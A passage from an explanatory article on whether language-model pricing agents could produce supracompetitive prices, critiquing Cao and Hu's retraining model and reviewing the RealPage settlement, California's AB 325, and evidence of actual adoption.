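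The earlier version of *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture* concludes that two ordinary practices could raise prices. One is setting a model to give consistent answers, which increases ρ, and the other is retraining it only every 6 to 12 months, which makes the batches large. The revised version adds that weakening the link between the model's tendency and sellers' prices has the opposite effect, for example if sellers use different providers or follow the model's advice less often.

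The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that both sellers face the same tendency in each round. Two separate requests to a language model share its weights but not its random draws. If each request had its own chance θ of favouring a high price, then h would equal l, the condition would fail for every r below 2, and retraining would always lead to low prices. The conclusion therefore holds only if something that varies from round to round affects both sellers, such as the same market news in both prompts. Setting a language model to give consistent answers does not create this shared variation.

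The model also gives little indication of how fast θ would change in practice. With the simulation's step sizes and very large batches, θ takes about 50 retrainings to rise from 0.5 to 0.8, or 25 years at two retrainings a year. The speed depends on the step sizes, and nobody has measured the right ones. Sellers in the model also send no record of their own market, whereas nearly every pricing agent in the experiments reads one. Cao and Hu leave this omission and the restriction to two sellers for later work.

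### What the law covers

RealPage sells software that recommends rents, and the US Justice Department sued it in 2024 over the software's use of data from competing landlords. The settlement that the department proposed in November 2025 would bar the software from using competitors' non-public data to calculate rents. RealPage could train its models on such data only if the data were at least 12 months old. A judge must find the settlement to be in the public interest before it becomes a court judgment, and it would not bind other software companies.

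California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, applies more widely. It defines a common pricing algorithm as a method that two or more firms use and that draws on competitors' data, public or private, to recommend or influence prices. Firms may not use or distribute one as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and may not coerce another firm into adopting the algorithm's recommended prices. The law also lets a lawsuit go ahead even if the plaintiff doesn't allege facts that tend to rule out independent action by the firms.

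Most of the experiments with language models do not involve the conduct these rules mainly target. Their agents read public prices and their own sales, without any agreement or coercion. Two firms that separately use the same language model and feed it each other's prices might meet California's definition, but meeting it would not by itself break the law. The firms in Baek and colleagues' model do not use competitors' data.

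Cao and Hu's retraining model comes closest to the practice that the settlement restricts, because the provider pools competing sellers' results. Requiring data to be at least 12 months old would delay the process but not stop it, because the model learns which kind of price earned more, and old records can show that just as well as new ones. The requirement is better suited to preventing software from using a competitor's current private information, such as its latest rents.

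### Evidence from actual use

Evidence that firms use language models for pricing is easier to find than evidence of how this affects prices. Alibaba's system on Xianyu gives sellers price recommendations in real time, according to a 2025 study that Cao and Hu cite. They also cite a 2024 McKinsey survey in which 90 per cent of retail executives at large companies had begun experimenting with generative AI, with pricing among the priorities. A consultancy they cite found that 55 per cent of European retailers planned to try it for dynamic pricing by 2025. These figures cover experiments and plans, so they are weak evidence of how many prices language models now set.

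Some of these systems also leave the final decision to a person. Bichler and colleagues describe commercial designs in which an agent prepares a price change for an employee to approve. An auditor would then have to predict the employee's decisions as well, and almost none of the experiments include such decisions.

No published field study appears to have measured prices before and after sellers adopted language-model agents. The nearest evidence concerns older pricing software at German petrol stations. Cao and Hu, summarising a study by Assad and colleagues, report that in local markets with two stations, margins rose by 28 per cent when both had adopted the software. Researchers could make the same comparison for language models if they knew which sellers use them and when they started, but shops rarely publish that information.
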